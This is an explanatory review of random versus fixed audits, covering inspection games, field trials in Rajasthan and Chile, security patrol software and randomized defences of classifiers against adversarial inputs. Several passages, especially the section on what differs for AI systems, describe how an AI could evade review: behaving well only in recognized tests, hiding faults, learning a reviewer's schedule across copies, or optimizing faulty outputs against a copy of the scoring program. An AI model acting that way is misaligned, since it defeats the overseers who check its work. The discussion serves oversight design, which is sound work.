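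They consider two restrictions, either of which guarantees that a best contract exists: the customer cannot commit to an inspection probability, or an inspection can only reduce the payment. Under either restriction, random inspection never costs the customer more than the best fixed rule, and in some cases it costs less. But it doesn't help in the example above if an inspection can only reduce the payment. The customer would have to pay the provider more than 1 to make a rare inspection matter, which outweighs the saving from inspecting less often, so always inspecting is best.

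### Many parties and one audit budget

The inspection game has a single inspected party. With many parties, the effect of an audit rule can depend on what each expects the others to do. Das and colleagues study applicants for benefits or loans who may overstate their claims, and they assume that the applicants end up in whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor.

In their example, two equally large groups of applicants are entitled to payments of 1 and 2. A member of the lower group who claims 2 receives it but pays a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the claim. Lying is worth 2 − 4*p*, where *p* is the probability of auditing a claim for 2, and honesty is worth 1, so the two are equal when *p* is 25%. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the agency's average benefit per applicant is nearly 1.875. At exactly 25%, the lower group is indifferent, and in the worst case all of them lie,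 which reduces the benefit to 0.25. There is no optimal audit probability, because 25.1% is better than 26% and 25.01% is better still. In practice, the agency should leave a margin above 25%, which reduces the benefit only slightly, to 1.85 at 30%.

A fixed number of audits creates a more serious problem. Suppose there are 100 applicants, 50 of them entitled to claim 2, and the agency can carry out 20 audits, spread at random over the claims for 2. If only the entitled applicants claim 2, each claim has a 40% chance of an audit, and the others have no incentive to lie. But if all 100 claim 2, the chance falls to 20%, and lying becomes worthwhile. Honesty and universal lying can therefore both be stable under the same rule. Das and colleagues prove that with 25 audits or fewer in this example, no way of allocating them rules out universal lying. With 30, a simple random spread is enough to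 rule it out, because each claim still has a 30% chance of an audit when all 100 applicants claim 2.

How an audit budget is divided can matter as much as its size. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) trains AI agents to report unsafe tasks after they have learned to keep quiet about them. One way of dividing the audits gives a first group of agents enough audits to learn to report regardless of what the others do. Its reports stop some of the unsafe tasks, so the next group has less to gain from silence and needs fewer audits, and so on through the remaining groups. With the same number of audits and the same total deterrence, the completion rate for unsafe tasks was 42 percentage points lower than under a division that strengthened whichever coalition had the weakest deterrence relative to its gains.

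### Where deterrence fails

Deterrence relies on the threat of a later penalty, which cannot reverse permanent damage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing an AI agent's actions may be impossible when they are consequential and irreversible. To prevent harm from such an action, an audit has to come before the action takes effect, and a 20% audit probability then prevents only 20% of the misconduct that the threat failed to deter.

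Suppose the reviewer thinks an output has a one in 500 chance of doing irreversible harm, whatever the audit probability. Let the harm be 1,000 units, where one unit is the burden of an audit. The expected harm of releasing an output unread is then 2 units, so the reviewer should read every output. If the chance were one in 5,000, the expected harm would be 0.2 units and the audit wouldn't be worthwhile. By the convexity argument, randomizing can't improve on these fixed rules, though some random checks may still help test the one in 500 estimate.

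Concealment can also defeat an audit. In Gans and Holden's model, stronger auditing reduces misconduct, but those who still engage in it hide it better. If the audit probability rises from 20% to 30% but better concealment cuts the reviewer's chance of noticing a cut corner from 80% to 40%, the chance of exposure falls from 16% to 12%. A drop in the number of catches may therefore reflect better concealment rather than less misconduct. If some agents gain more from misconduct than they lose by erasing the evidence, no combination of audit probability and penalty will deter every agent. The auditor then needs better records or fewer ways for agents to tamper with them.

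It is also unclear whether penalties can influence an AI system's behavior. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies when people act on behalf of others, will work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adds that it can be very hard to trace a harmful outcome to a particular agent, and that a developer can slightly change a banned model and release it under a new name, whereas a banned company director remains the same person. However, the paper also describes simulations by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together, but did so much less as the penalty for above-average prices increased.

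Those programs were still learning, so the penalty directly changed what they did. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only in this sense, to mean a training signal that makes some behaviour more likely. A model that is no longer in training will respond to the probability of an audit only if it takes the possible consequences into account and they matter to its goals. Relying on deterrence for such a model therefore assumes something about those goals, which are often what the audit was supposed to protect against.

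*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* proposes a way to discipline an AI system that nobody can punish. The overseer mixes the real task with tests and keeps the AI from knowing which is which, or from remembering earlier tests. A misaligned AI that misbehaves in a test reveals itself and never gets the real task. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), an overseer who commits to a testing procedure can add enough tests to make the AI behave, or expose it, as reliably as desired. If the overseer can't commit, the tests can still expose the AI.

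Suppose an AI faces nine tests before the real task, and it misbehaves with the same probability *m* each time because it can't tell the ten occasions apart. To do harm, it has to behave in all nine tests and then misbehave in the real task, which happens with probability *m*(1 − *m*)⁹. This is at most 3.9% for any *m*, and with 99 tests the maximum falls below 0.4%. This limit doesn't depend on penalizing the AI, but it no longer holds if the AI can recognize the real task.

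## What trials of unpredictable inspection have found

The deterrence calculations assume that the inspected party knows the audit probability and weighs it against the penalty. In practice, people usually have to infer an inspector's habits from experience, and they may get them wrong, so experiments are needed to find out whether unpredictable inspection deters them better than a regular schedule. Two large field trials, one on drink-driving in India and one on illegal fish sales in Chile, tested this by randomly assigning each place a kind of schedule.

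### Fixed and changing schedules

The first trial, described in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024), began in 2010 at 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where police had hardly ever tested drivers for alcohol. Before anyone knew which schedule each station would get, the police ranked the three best places in each area to catch drunk drivers. Then 75 stations held all their checkpoints at the best place on the best day of the week, 72 moved them among the three places on random days, and 76 held none. The checkpoints ran one to three times a week for one to three months.

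Over the campaign and the following three months, night-time accidents fell by 35% and night-time deaths by 36% at stations with moving checkpoints. The estimated falls at stations with fixed checkpoints were much smaller and could have been due to chance. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths, which were rarer. The abstract gives lower figures for moving checkpoints, 17% and 25%, but according to the main text these are averages over both schedules.

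The Chilean trial tested enforcement of a ban on catching or selling hake in September, when the fish reproduces. Vendors travel between street markets in groups, following the same pattern each week. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, studied 106 of these groups during the 2015 ban. Government inspectors visited 39 groups on a regular schedule and 44 on days that the researchers varied at random, and did not visit the rest. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. To measure the effect, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake on about 900 stall visits.

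Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with no inspections. Regular inspections reduced it by only 6 points, which could have been due to chance. If the two schedules were equally effective, a gap this large would arise less than 4% of the time. The unpredictable schedule cost more to run because inspectors had to be on call for longer. A publicity campaign asking shoppers not to buy hake reduced the share by about 13 points without any inspections.

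Both trials support changing the schedule, but neither shows how much of the benefit came from unpredictability. The moving checkpoints in Rajasthan also covered three roads instead of one. In Chile, the vendors were at different markets on different days, so changing the day of a visit usually changed the market too. A stricter test would include a third group with a published rotation, such as the first road on Mondays and the second on Thursdays. That group's checkpoints would cover all the roads, but drivers could still avoid them every night. The Rajasthan police carried out only about 63% of the planned checkpoints, which may have made even the fixed schedule somewhat hard to predict.

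### What drivers and vendors learned

Fixed checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers as the weeks passed, while the number caught at moving checkpoints stayed about the same. Holding fixed checkpoints more often also reduced the number caught per night, which suggests that drivers were learning to avoid them.

Fixed checkpoints may have kept drunk drivers off the next road too. After the campaign, Banerjee and colleagues had police hold one final check at the second-best place in each area, where the stations with fixed checkpoints had never held one. Stations that had moved their checkpoints caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than stations that had held no checkpoints. Those with fixed checkpoints caught 32% fewer on average, but this difference was not statistically clear. Banerjee and colleagues think drivers who met police on the main road assumed the second was risky too. Their model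 of how drivers learn suggests that many tried the third road instead, where they had expected few checks from the start.

Chilean vendors learned which markets the inspectors skipped and what the inspectors overlooked. Some hid hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put it on ice and said it had been caught legally in August, an excuse that inspectors often accepted. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected groups were using one of these tricks.

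This may explain why two visits a week reduced sales by only 7 points, compared with 16 points for one visit a week. The difference could be chance, but Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think that each visit taught vendors more about how to avoid a fine. In their model, more frequent visits work better in the long run, once vendors have little left to learn. Even if vendors can't predict when the inspector will come, each visit shows them how the inspector searches.

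### Patrol schedules computed from games

Security agencies have used random schedules against much more serious threats, with weaker evidence that they work. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) quotes a Los Angeles airport police official who estimated that terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months, looking for patterns. In August 2007, the airport police began using ARMOR, a program for placing checkpoints and dog patrols. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that ARMOR solves a larger version of the guard's problem with two doors. It accounts for the value of each target and several kinds of attacker, then draws a schedule from the resulting probabilities. Officers can adjust the schedule, and the program warns them if a change might weaken it.

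The police gave very positive feedback after a six-month trial of ARMOR. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), a later review by some of the developers, adds that gun and drug seizures rose significantly after ARMOR was introduced, and that the police went on using it for ten years. But comparing one airport before and after a change can't rule out other causes, and drug seizures don't measure how many terrorist attacks were prevented.

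The evidence for two related systems is similar. The Transportation Security Administration evaluated the software that assigns air marshals to US flights and found it useful. The US Coast Guard found that its patrols became less predictable with such software, and it reported more illicit activity in port with no extra resources. The increase in reports could mean that patrols were finding more or that more was going on. The less predictable patrols show that the software worked as designed, but not that it discouraged anyone.

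Attacks are so rare that it is nearly impossible to test directly whether an inspection schedule reduces them. Suppose a site is attacked once every ten years on average. The chance of five years without an attack is 61% if a new schedule has no effect and 78% if it halves the risk, so five years without an attack is only weak evidence that the schedule works. Computer scientists can measure how fast a scheduling program runs or prove that its answer is optimal, but Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, warn that such tests may be largely irrelevant to a system in use.

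Fare evasion is common enough to measure. In 2013, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues tested two kinds of random patrol on a Los Angeles metro line over 21 weekdays. One gave every available move the same probability. The other used probabilities computed from a game-theoretic model that accounted for passenger numbers and train times. The officers did not know which kind of schedule they had. They could ask for a new one if they thought their location was unproductive, and they asked on eight of the ten days with equal probabilities but never with the computed schedule.

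| Average per 30 minutes of patrol | Computed probabilities | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers checked | 96.8 | 60.9 |
| Passengers caught without a valid ticket | 15.5 | 9.6 |
| Share of checked passengers caught | 16% | 16% |

The computed schedule caught more people because officers using it checked more passengers, not because those passengers were more likely to be evading the fare. The trial is good evidence for choosing the probabilities carefully, as the guard did by standing at the first door 75% of the time instead of tossing a fair coin. It provides no evidence on whether random patrols are better than fixed ones, because both schedules were random. The sheriff's department was unwilling to risk a fixed schedule, and 21 days of short patrols would probably have given passengers too little time to learn one anyway.

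A separate exercise compared computed schedules with ones that people had written. Eighty officers patrolled ten stations, and observers rated how secure each station seemed. *Security Games in the Field* (Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues, 2014) reports higher ratings for the computed schedules on 11 of 12 questions. But the officers always used the human schedules first, so practice may have contributed to the difference. The ratings also didn't measure how hard the stations were to attack.

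### Penalties in laboratory games

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of penalties from the effect of inspections. In the equilibrium of an inspection game without commitment, a higher penalty leads to fewer inspections but leaves the rate of misconduct unchanged. Heiko Rauhut tested this prediction in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), with participants who could steal money from each other and inspectors who could pay to catch them. With a higher penalty, the inspectors inspected less, as predicted, but the other participants also stole less.

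Daniele Nosenzo and colleagues found a related departure from theory in *Encouraging Compliance* (2014), where an employer could pay to check whether a worker had made an effort. In theory, if the employer has to pay a bonus whenever a check finds good work, checks become less attractive and workers should shirk more, but the bonuses did not have this effect.

One explanation is that people respond to changes in their own payoffs more than the equilibrium allows. Misconduct stays at the equilibrium rate after a penalty doubles only if offenders expect inspectors to inspect less often and fully exploit that. Many people probably notice only that the penalty is higher. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes similar departures from equilibrium in bargaining. For example, a program that kept to its equilibrium offers in a simulated fishing dispute frustrated the people negotiating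 with it, and the talks often ended without agreement. Higher penalties may therefore deter people even where an inspector can't commit to an audit rate, but that depends on human habits that an AI system may not share.

### Random checks alongside risk scores

Inspectors who can estimate risk usually find more by checking the riskiest cases. Perrault and colleagues describe an eight-month test in a national park, where rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in areas a model had rated at high risk of poaching as in areas it had rated low-risk. A patrol that ignored these ratings would have spent much of its time in places with few snares.

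But the rangers could measure this tenfold difference only because they also walked the low-risk areas. A risk model learns from past inspections, so if inspectors go only where the model predicts high risk, they get no new information about other places. If poachers move there, the model will continue to rate those places as safe. The US Internal Revenue Service has a similar problem with tax returns. It selects many audits by estimated risk, but it also audits a random sample to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the formulas it uses to score other returns.

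Setting aside some checks for randomly chosen outputs can reduce the number of faults a reviewer finds. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, and a scoring program flags 100 of them as risky. Faults occur in 10% of the flagged outputs and 1% of the others, and the reviewer has time for 100 checks. Checking all the flagged outputs finds 10 faults. Checking 80 flagged outputs and 20 of the others, chosen at random, finds 8.2 on average.

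Suppose the system learns to make faulty work look safe, so that the two fault rates are reversed. A reviewer who checks only flagged outputs finds about one fault instead of ten and may conclude that the system has improved. The 20 random checks have an 88% chance of finding at least one fault among the supposedly safe outputs, where the reviewer had expected almost none. Random checks therefore miss about two faults per batch when the scores work, but they can reveal that the scores have stopped working.

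A random share of inspections can also maintain deterrence. Banerjee and colleagues used their model of driver learning to work out how best to use 20 checkpoints. If drivers start with the beliefs they had in Rajasthan, the best campaign lasts 100 days and puts only 40% of the checkpoints on the main road, because the police have to convince drivers that the other roads are risky too. If drivers already know how such campaigns work, the best one lasts 20 days and puts 90% on the main road. The other 10% keeps drivers from knowing that the other roads are free of police. In the simulation, this second campaign reduces drunk driving by 97%, but that figure is uncertain because it depends on how much drivers dread a checkpoint, which the trial measured very imprecisely.

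Checks that are spread too thinly can fail to deter anyone. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model implies that in the long run an inspector with very little capacity should concentrate on one market. Suppose an inspector can visit one of two markets each week, and vendors stop selling hake only if the chance of a visit is above 60%. Choosing the market by coin toss gives each a 50% chance of a visit, so sales continue in both. Always visiting the same market at least stops sales there. If a 40% chance were enough to deter vendors, choosing by coin toss would stop sales in both markets.

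### What differs for AI systems

Many copies of an AI system can run at once, and they may share what they learn. Drivers in Rajasthan seem to have learned mainly from their own encounters with the police. If news of a checkpoint had spread quickly, the police would have caught far fewer drivers over the next few days, but Banerjee and colleagues found no particularly strong drop. In Chile, they found some signs that news spread. About 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within ten kilometres of an inspected group hid or froze their hake, and none did further away. A thousand copies of an AI system with a shared memory could find out in a day that a reviewer checks every fifth output, if they could see which outputs were checked. If the reviewer instead made a separate random draw for each output, no number of copies could find such a pattern, but they could still learn what the reviewer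 tends to miss.

Copies also help the reviewer because, if they all run the same model, a fault found in one is a reason to check the rest for it. Finding that one vendor is dishonest is much weaker evidence about other vendors.

A tester can restore an AI system to the same state many times and vary only what the system knows about the audit schedule. The tester could then easily compare random checks with a known rotation that covers the same cases, which neither field trial did. But the results would be misleading if the system could tell that it was being tested.

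An opponent can use repeated attempts to practice evading inspection. Chilean vendors had to risk real fines to learn what inspectors overlooked. An AI system with a copy of the reviewer's scoring program could privately try thousands of versions of a faulty output and submit one that the program rated as safe. This practice would not help it avoid a check chosen at random after it had submitted the work.

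An AI system's response to penalties is also less stable than a person's. A $200 fine matters about as much to a fish vendor from one week to the next, but further training can change how an AI system responds. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this in their model with an extra gain from misconduct that changes over time, since ordinary training can reward a plausible wrong answer over an admission of uncertainty. An audit probability that was high enough to deter misconduct can therefore become too low after further training.

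## Whether a fixed classifier can match a randomized one

A random audit hides which outputs the reviewer will read. A classifier can use chance in a similar way, by picking one of several trained models at random to label each input. Anyone who alters an input to get it mislabelled then can't know in advance which model will label it. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about whether this gives any protection that a single fixed classifier couldn't.

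They compare classifiers by *adversarial risk*, the expected error when an opponent may alter each input within a set limit. For a randomized classifier, the opponent knows every model and its probability of being picked, but not which one will be drawn. The measure averages over draws, so it doesn't account for an opponent who can try repeatedly.

### A price on attacking

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, argued that for any fixed classifier there is a randomized one that does better. Their theorem covers problems with two classes, such as cats and dogs, where the opponent incurs a small penalty for each input it alters because doing so takes computation or risks detection.

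Against a fixed classifier, this opponent alters only inputs that it can push across the boundary between the classes. It moves cats near the boundary to the dog side, and dogs near the boundary to the cat side. A defender who expected this attack would swap the labels in a narrow strip on each side of the boundary, but the opponent could then attack the swapped version. As with the guard and the two doors, whatever fixed choices the two sides make, one side would always gain by changing its choice.

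Pinot and colleagues therefore mix the original classifier with the swapped one. Suppose an error is worth 1 to the opponent, the penalty for altering an input is 0.2, and the original classifier is used 90% of the time. An altered input from near the boundary fools the original classifier but not the swapped one, so the opponent gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, compared with 0.8 against the original classifier alone. For an input slightly further from the boundary, an alteration can fool only the swapped classifier. The expected gain of 0.1 is less than the penalty, so the opponent leaves the input alone.

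The theorem requires the original classifier's probability to be greater than both the penalty and 1 minus the penalty, which here means more than 80%. As the penalty approaches zero, the required probability approaches 100% and the mixture approaches the original classifier, so the theorem gives no reason to randomize against an opponent who can alter inputs without penalty. The theorem also assumes that the opponent doesn't randomize, but this matters little because an opponent who knows the defender's probabilities gains nothing by randomizing.

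Assuming a penalty for attacking is realistic when people change their own details to pass a test, since faking usually takes money or effort. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives conditions under which the best randomized classifier beats the best fixed one against such gaming. It also notes that existing regulations may restrict randomized classifiers in some areas.

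### The matching penny gap

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues dropped the penalty in 2023 and asked when a random choice among a set of fixed classifiers beats the best one in the set. The answer depends on whether there are inputs where the opponent can fool each classifier separately but not all of them with the same altered input. On such inputs, the opponent has to guess which classifier will be chosen, as in the game of matching pennies, where one player wins if two hidden coins show the same side.

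For a given input, the *matching penny gap* is the total probability of the classifiers that the opponent can fool one at a time, minus the largest total probability that it can fool with a single altered version. Averaging over inputs gives

risk of the mixture = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap.

A mixture therefore beats the best classifier in the set exactly when the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the best classifier's risk. If the classifiers have parallel boundaries, the gap is zero, because a move that crosses the further boundary also crosses the nearer one. At the other extreme, the paper describes infinitely many classifiers that each fail on exactly one altered version of an input, a different one for each classifier. Each has an adversarial risk of 1, but choosing among them uniformly at random gives a risk of 0.

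A smaller example has four inputs in a plane, and the opponent can move each by a distance of up to 1. The centre input, at (0, 1), belongs to class 1 and makes up half of the data. The other three belong to class 0 and make up a sixth each: the left input at (−2.7, 1.1), the right input at (2.7, 1.1) and the bottom input at (0, −2). The available classifiers are straight lines with class 1 on one side and class 0 on the other. A line protects an input if the input is on the correct side and more than 1 away from the line.

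A line that doesn't protect the centre input has a risk of at least 1/2. A line that does can protect only one of the other three inputs, so the lowest risk any line can achieve is 1/3. Line A protects the centre and left inputs, and its mirror image, line B, protects the centre and right inputs. The bottom input is on the correct side of both lines, but only about 0.6 away from each. The opponent can fool line A by moving this input up and to the right, or line B by moving it up and to the left. No single move fools both lines, and moving the input straight up doesn't fool either of them.

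If the defender picks one of the two lines with a fair coin flip, the opponent succeeds half the time on each of the three class 0 inputs, so the risk is 3 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/4. The formula gives the same answer, since the gap is 1/2 at the bottom input and zero elsewhere, which averages to 1/12, and 1/3 − 1/12 = 1/4. If the opponent learns which line the defender picked, the risk returns to 1/3.

### A fixed classifier outside the set

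Flipping a coin between the two lines does better than any single straight line, but a fixed classifier doesn't have to be a straight line. One alternative outputs "class 1" only where both lines do, so its boundary is a corner. The left input is safe because line A always classifies it correctly, and the right input is safe because line B does. The bottom input is safe because no move makes both lines misclassify it.

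| Input | Line A | Line B | Fair coin | Class 1 if either line says so | Class 1 only if both lines say so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (1/2 of the data) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left (1/6) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Right (1/6) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bottom (1/6) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Adversarial risk** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that something similar is possible for every randomized classifier with two classes. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the randomized classifier answers "class 1" on input *x*. For any threshold *α* between 0 and 1, a fixed classifier can answer "class 1" whenever *h*(*x*) is above *α*. In the example, *h* is always 0, 1/2 or 1, so a threshold below 1/2 gives the "either" rule and a threshold of 1/2 or more gives the "both" rule.

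At least one threshold does as well as the randomized classifier. Suppose the opponent wants a class 0 input labelled as class 1, and the highest *h* it can reach is 0.7. It succeeds 70% of the time against the randomized classifier. Against a threshold classifier, it succeeds if the threshold is below 0.7, as 70% of thresholds are. The same holds for class 1 inputs, where the opponent looks for the lowest *h*. For a mixture of finitely many classifiers, the average risk over all thresholds therefore equals the risk of the randomized classifier, and some threshold must do at least as well as the average. In the table, the "either" and "both" rules have an average risk of 1/4, the same as the coin.

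This is the convexity argument again. Unlike in the two-module example, it works here even though the opponent knows the classifier, because the altered input with the highest *h* is the opponent's best choice whatever the threshold is.

Randomizing can beat every classifier in a limited set even when a fixed classifier outside the set does at least as well. If the set contains the "either" and "both" combinations of all its members, a random choice among finitely many of them can't improve on the best that fixed members can achieve. Pinot and colleagues' theorem isn't a counterexample, because their opponent weighs the chance of success against a penalty when deciding whether to attack.

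The threshold classifier also needs no secret, because it makes no random draw. To find it, a designer can start with a trained mixture and compare thresholds. A mixture of ten equally likely models gives only ten rules, from "at least one model predicts class 1" to "all ten do". Unequal probabilities can give up to 1,024 (2¹⁰). But the designer has to estimate each rule's risk by attacking it, so a weak attack may lead to the wrong choice. The fixed rule also has to run all ten models on every input, whereas the randomized classifier runs one. The theorem doesn't show how to train a single network that matches the fixed rule.

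### More than two classes

With three classes, a randomized classifier's output is no longer a single number that can be compared with a threshold. Suppose three equally common inputs belong to different classes, and the opponent can alter any two of them into the same input, but not all three. A fixed classifier must give one answer for each shared input, and that answer is wrong for one of the two originals. It can therefore classify at most one of the three originals correctly whatever the opponent does, so its risk is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can give each of the two possible classes a probability of 1/2 at each shared input, which lowers the risk to 1/2. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim published this example in 2023.

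*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) identifies many more such cases. In one, five inputs of different classes form a ring, and the opponent can alter each to match either of its neighbours. A fixed classifier can't protect two neighbours at once, so it can protect at most two of the five inputs, and its lowest possible risk is 3/5. Here too, randomizing lowers the risk, to 1/2.

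Let *q*ᵢ be the chance that the classifier gets input *i* right under the worst alteration. Suppose the opponent can alter several inputs of different classes into the same one, as in these examples. The probabilities of the classifier's answers at that meeting point add up to 1, so the *q*ᵢ of those inputs can add up to at most 1. A fixed classifier can only set each *q*ᵢ to 0 or 1, but a randomized one can also use any value in between. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) wrote the search for the best randomized classifier as a linear programme, a kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. Finding the best fixed classifier is an integer problem, which is generally much harder.

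The same approach shows why randomness doesn't help with two classes. Neighbours in a ring of conflicts must belong to different classes. With only two classes, the classes alternate around the ring, so it has an even number of inputs. A fixed classifier can then protect every other input, which already gives a risk of 1/2 when the inputs are equally common.

The advantage of randomizing can be large when there are many classes. If the opponent can alter any two of 100 inputs into a common input, but never three, and each input has its own class, the best fixed classifier has a risk of 99%, compared with 50% for the best randomized one. But randomizing doesn't always help when inputs conflict. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes three inputs that the opponent can alter into one common input. The best randomized classifier gives each class a probability of 1/3,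 for a risk of 2/3, and a fixed classifier can match this by protecting one of the three inputs. Moving one input even slightly out of reach of the others lowers the best achievable risk to 1/3.

It is unclear how often real data have a structure that favours randomness. Attacks on photographs are often limited in how much they may change each pixel. Under that limit, if every pair of inputs in a group can meet, the whole group can meet at one point, so the example with three classes can't occur, though the ring of five can. If no two inputs of different classes can meet, the best risk is zero with or without randomness. Changes too slight for people to notice will rarely turn a photograph of a cat and one of a truck into the same picture, so conflicts are probably uncommon in collections such as CIFAR-10. If so, most errors under attack come from imperfect training, and randomness is useful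 mainly if it improves the models that people can train.

### What trained mixtures achieve

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) calculates how much a random choice among given models can help, for any number of classes. Let two models have adversarial risks *r*₁ and *r*₂, and let *s* be the share of inputs on which the opponent can fool each model separately but not both at once. Randomizing beats both models only if *s* is greater than the difference between *r*₁ and *r*₂. In that case, it is best to use each model half the time, which gives a risk of ½(*r*₁ + *r*₂ − *s*). Otherwise, the defender should always use the better model. For lines A and B, the formula gives ½(1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6) = 1/4, as before.

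This result helps explain why the mixture that Pinot and colleagues trained was weak. They trained one model on altered images to make it robust, then trained a second in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first, and used the second 20% of the time. They reported 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for the robust model alone, but stronger attacks broke the defence in 2022. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an opponent could fool the second model on every image. With risks of 58% for the robust model and 100% for the second, randomizing helps only if *s* is above 42%, and in that case an equal split would be better than 80/20.

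For more models, ordered from the lowest risk to the highest, no mixture can have a risk below the smallest of *r*₁, *r*₂/2, *r*₃/3 and so on. Five models with a risk of 58% each could therefore reach 11.6% at best. Trained mixtures have a much higher risk than this bound. When Dbouk and Shanbhag trained five small networks in turn, each on images altered to attack the mixture so far, the risk fell only from 58.0% to 52.7%. An altered image that fools one network usually fools the others too, which keeps the matching penny gap small.

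Their mixtures did save computation. They compared a random choice among four networks with a fixed ensemble that combines the scores of four networks. The random choice needed only a quarter of the computation per image, and robust accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on each of three network designs. The fixed ensembles were 0.6 to 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered images. But a random choice can't have a higher adversarial risk than its worst member, a guarantee that ensembles that average scores lack.

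### Fixing the noise in advance

Many randomized classifiers use one model with random noise instead of a few separate models. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, derandomize these by drawing *t* sets of noise once, keeping them, and always returning the majority answer over the same *t* sets. Let |*A*| be the number of altered versions of an input that the opponent can choose from. The theorem uses

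*t* = (100/*η*²) × ln(|*A*|/*δ*)

draws, where *η* is a safety margin below one half and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the fixed classifier's adversarial risk is then at most *δ* plus the share of inputs on which the randomized classifier can err with a probability of ½ − *η* or more.

The logarithm appears because the chance that the majority is wrong on any one altered version shrinks exponentially as *t* grows. With *η* at 0.25 and *δ* at 1%, a thousand possible alterations require about 18,400 draws, and a million require about 29,500. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the opponent can change each by up to eight steps in either direction, there are 17³⁰⁷² possible alterations, and the formula gives about 14 million draws. The constant of 100 is larger than necessary, and a standard probability bound reduces the number of draws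 to about 70,000, which is still a lot of runs for each image.

The guarantee covers every possible alteration at once, so it holds even if the opponent knows all the draws, as long as the set of possible alterations is finite and doesn't depend on the draws. The randomized classifier faced a much weaker opponent. Liu and Wei count robustness as genuine only if it survives an attacker who knows the fixed noise. A vote over enough fixed draws can meet that standard even when a single fixed pattern does not.

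As with retries, the spread of errors across inputs matters, but here an even spread is better. If the randomized classifier errs at most 10% of the time on every input, the vote's risk is at most 1%. If it instead averages 10% by erring half the time on a fifth of the inputs, the theorem allows the vote to fail on that entire fifth. In the example with three classes, the best randomized classifier errs half the time on every input under attack, so the theorem guarantees nothing and is consistent with the proof that no fixed classifier can match the randomized one there.

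Ahmadi and colleagues also tried fixing the draws before training. They trained 11 networks on CIFAR-10, each with its own fixed set of random filters in the first layer, and took a majority vote. Against a common gradient-based attack, robust accuracy was 63.0%, compared with 62.5% for an earlier design in which one network votes over 30 fresh draws of the filters. The theorem doesn't explain this gain, because it concerns a single classifier whose training ignores which draws will be kept. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether a version of the theorem could explain it. Having 11 trained networks instead of one may account for the difference. AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that usually finds more errors than the common one, found fewer here, leaving robust accuracy at 67.0% for the 11 networks and 65.9% for the earlier design. The attacks therefore probably missed some errors in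 both designs.

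## Randomized smoothing: a fixed rule estimated by random sampling

Ahmadi and colleagues needed a very large number of fixed noise patterns for their guarantee, partly because their theorem assumes nothing about the kind of noise. Randomized smoothing uses noise with a known bell-shaped distribution, which lets researchers calculate how much a small change to an image can shift the vote. This calculation gives a *certified radius*, a distance within which no change to the image alters the smoothed classifier's answer.

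### From noise to a certified radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to turn any base classifier, such as a neural network that labels photographs, into a smoothed classifier. The method uses Gaussian noise, adding a separate random number to every colour value in the photograph. These numbers have mean zero, and their standard deviation σ sets the noise level. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give the noisy photograph.

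Nobody can run a neural network on all possible noise, so the procedure works with samples:

1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies of the image, usually 100, and note the commonest label.
2. Run it on many new copies, usually 100,000, and count how often that label comes up.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound *p* on the label's true share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
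4. If *p* is above one half, report the label and the radius *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the winning label may have won the first batch partly by chance, which would inflate its share there. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so a label with a 90% share at σ = 0.5 has a radius of about 0.64.

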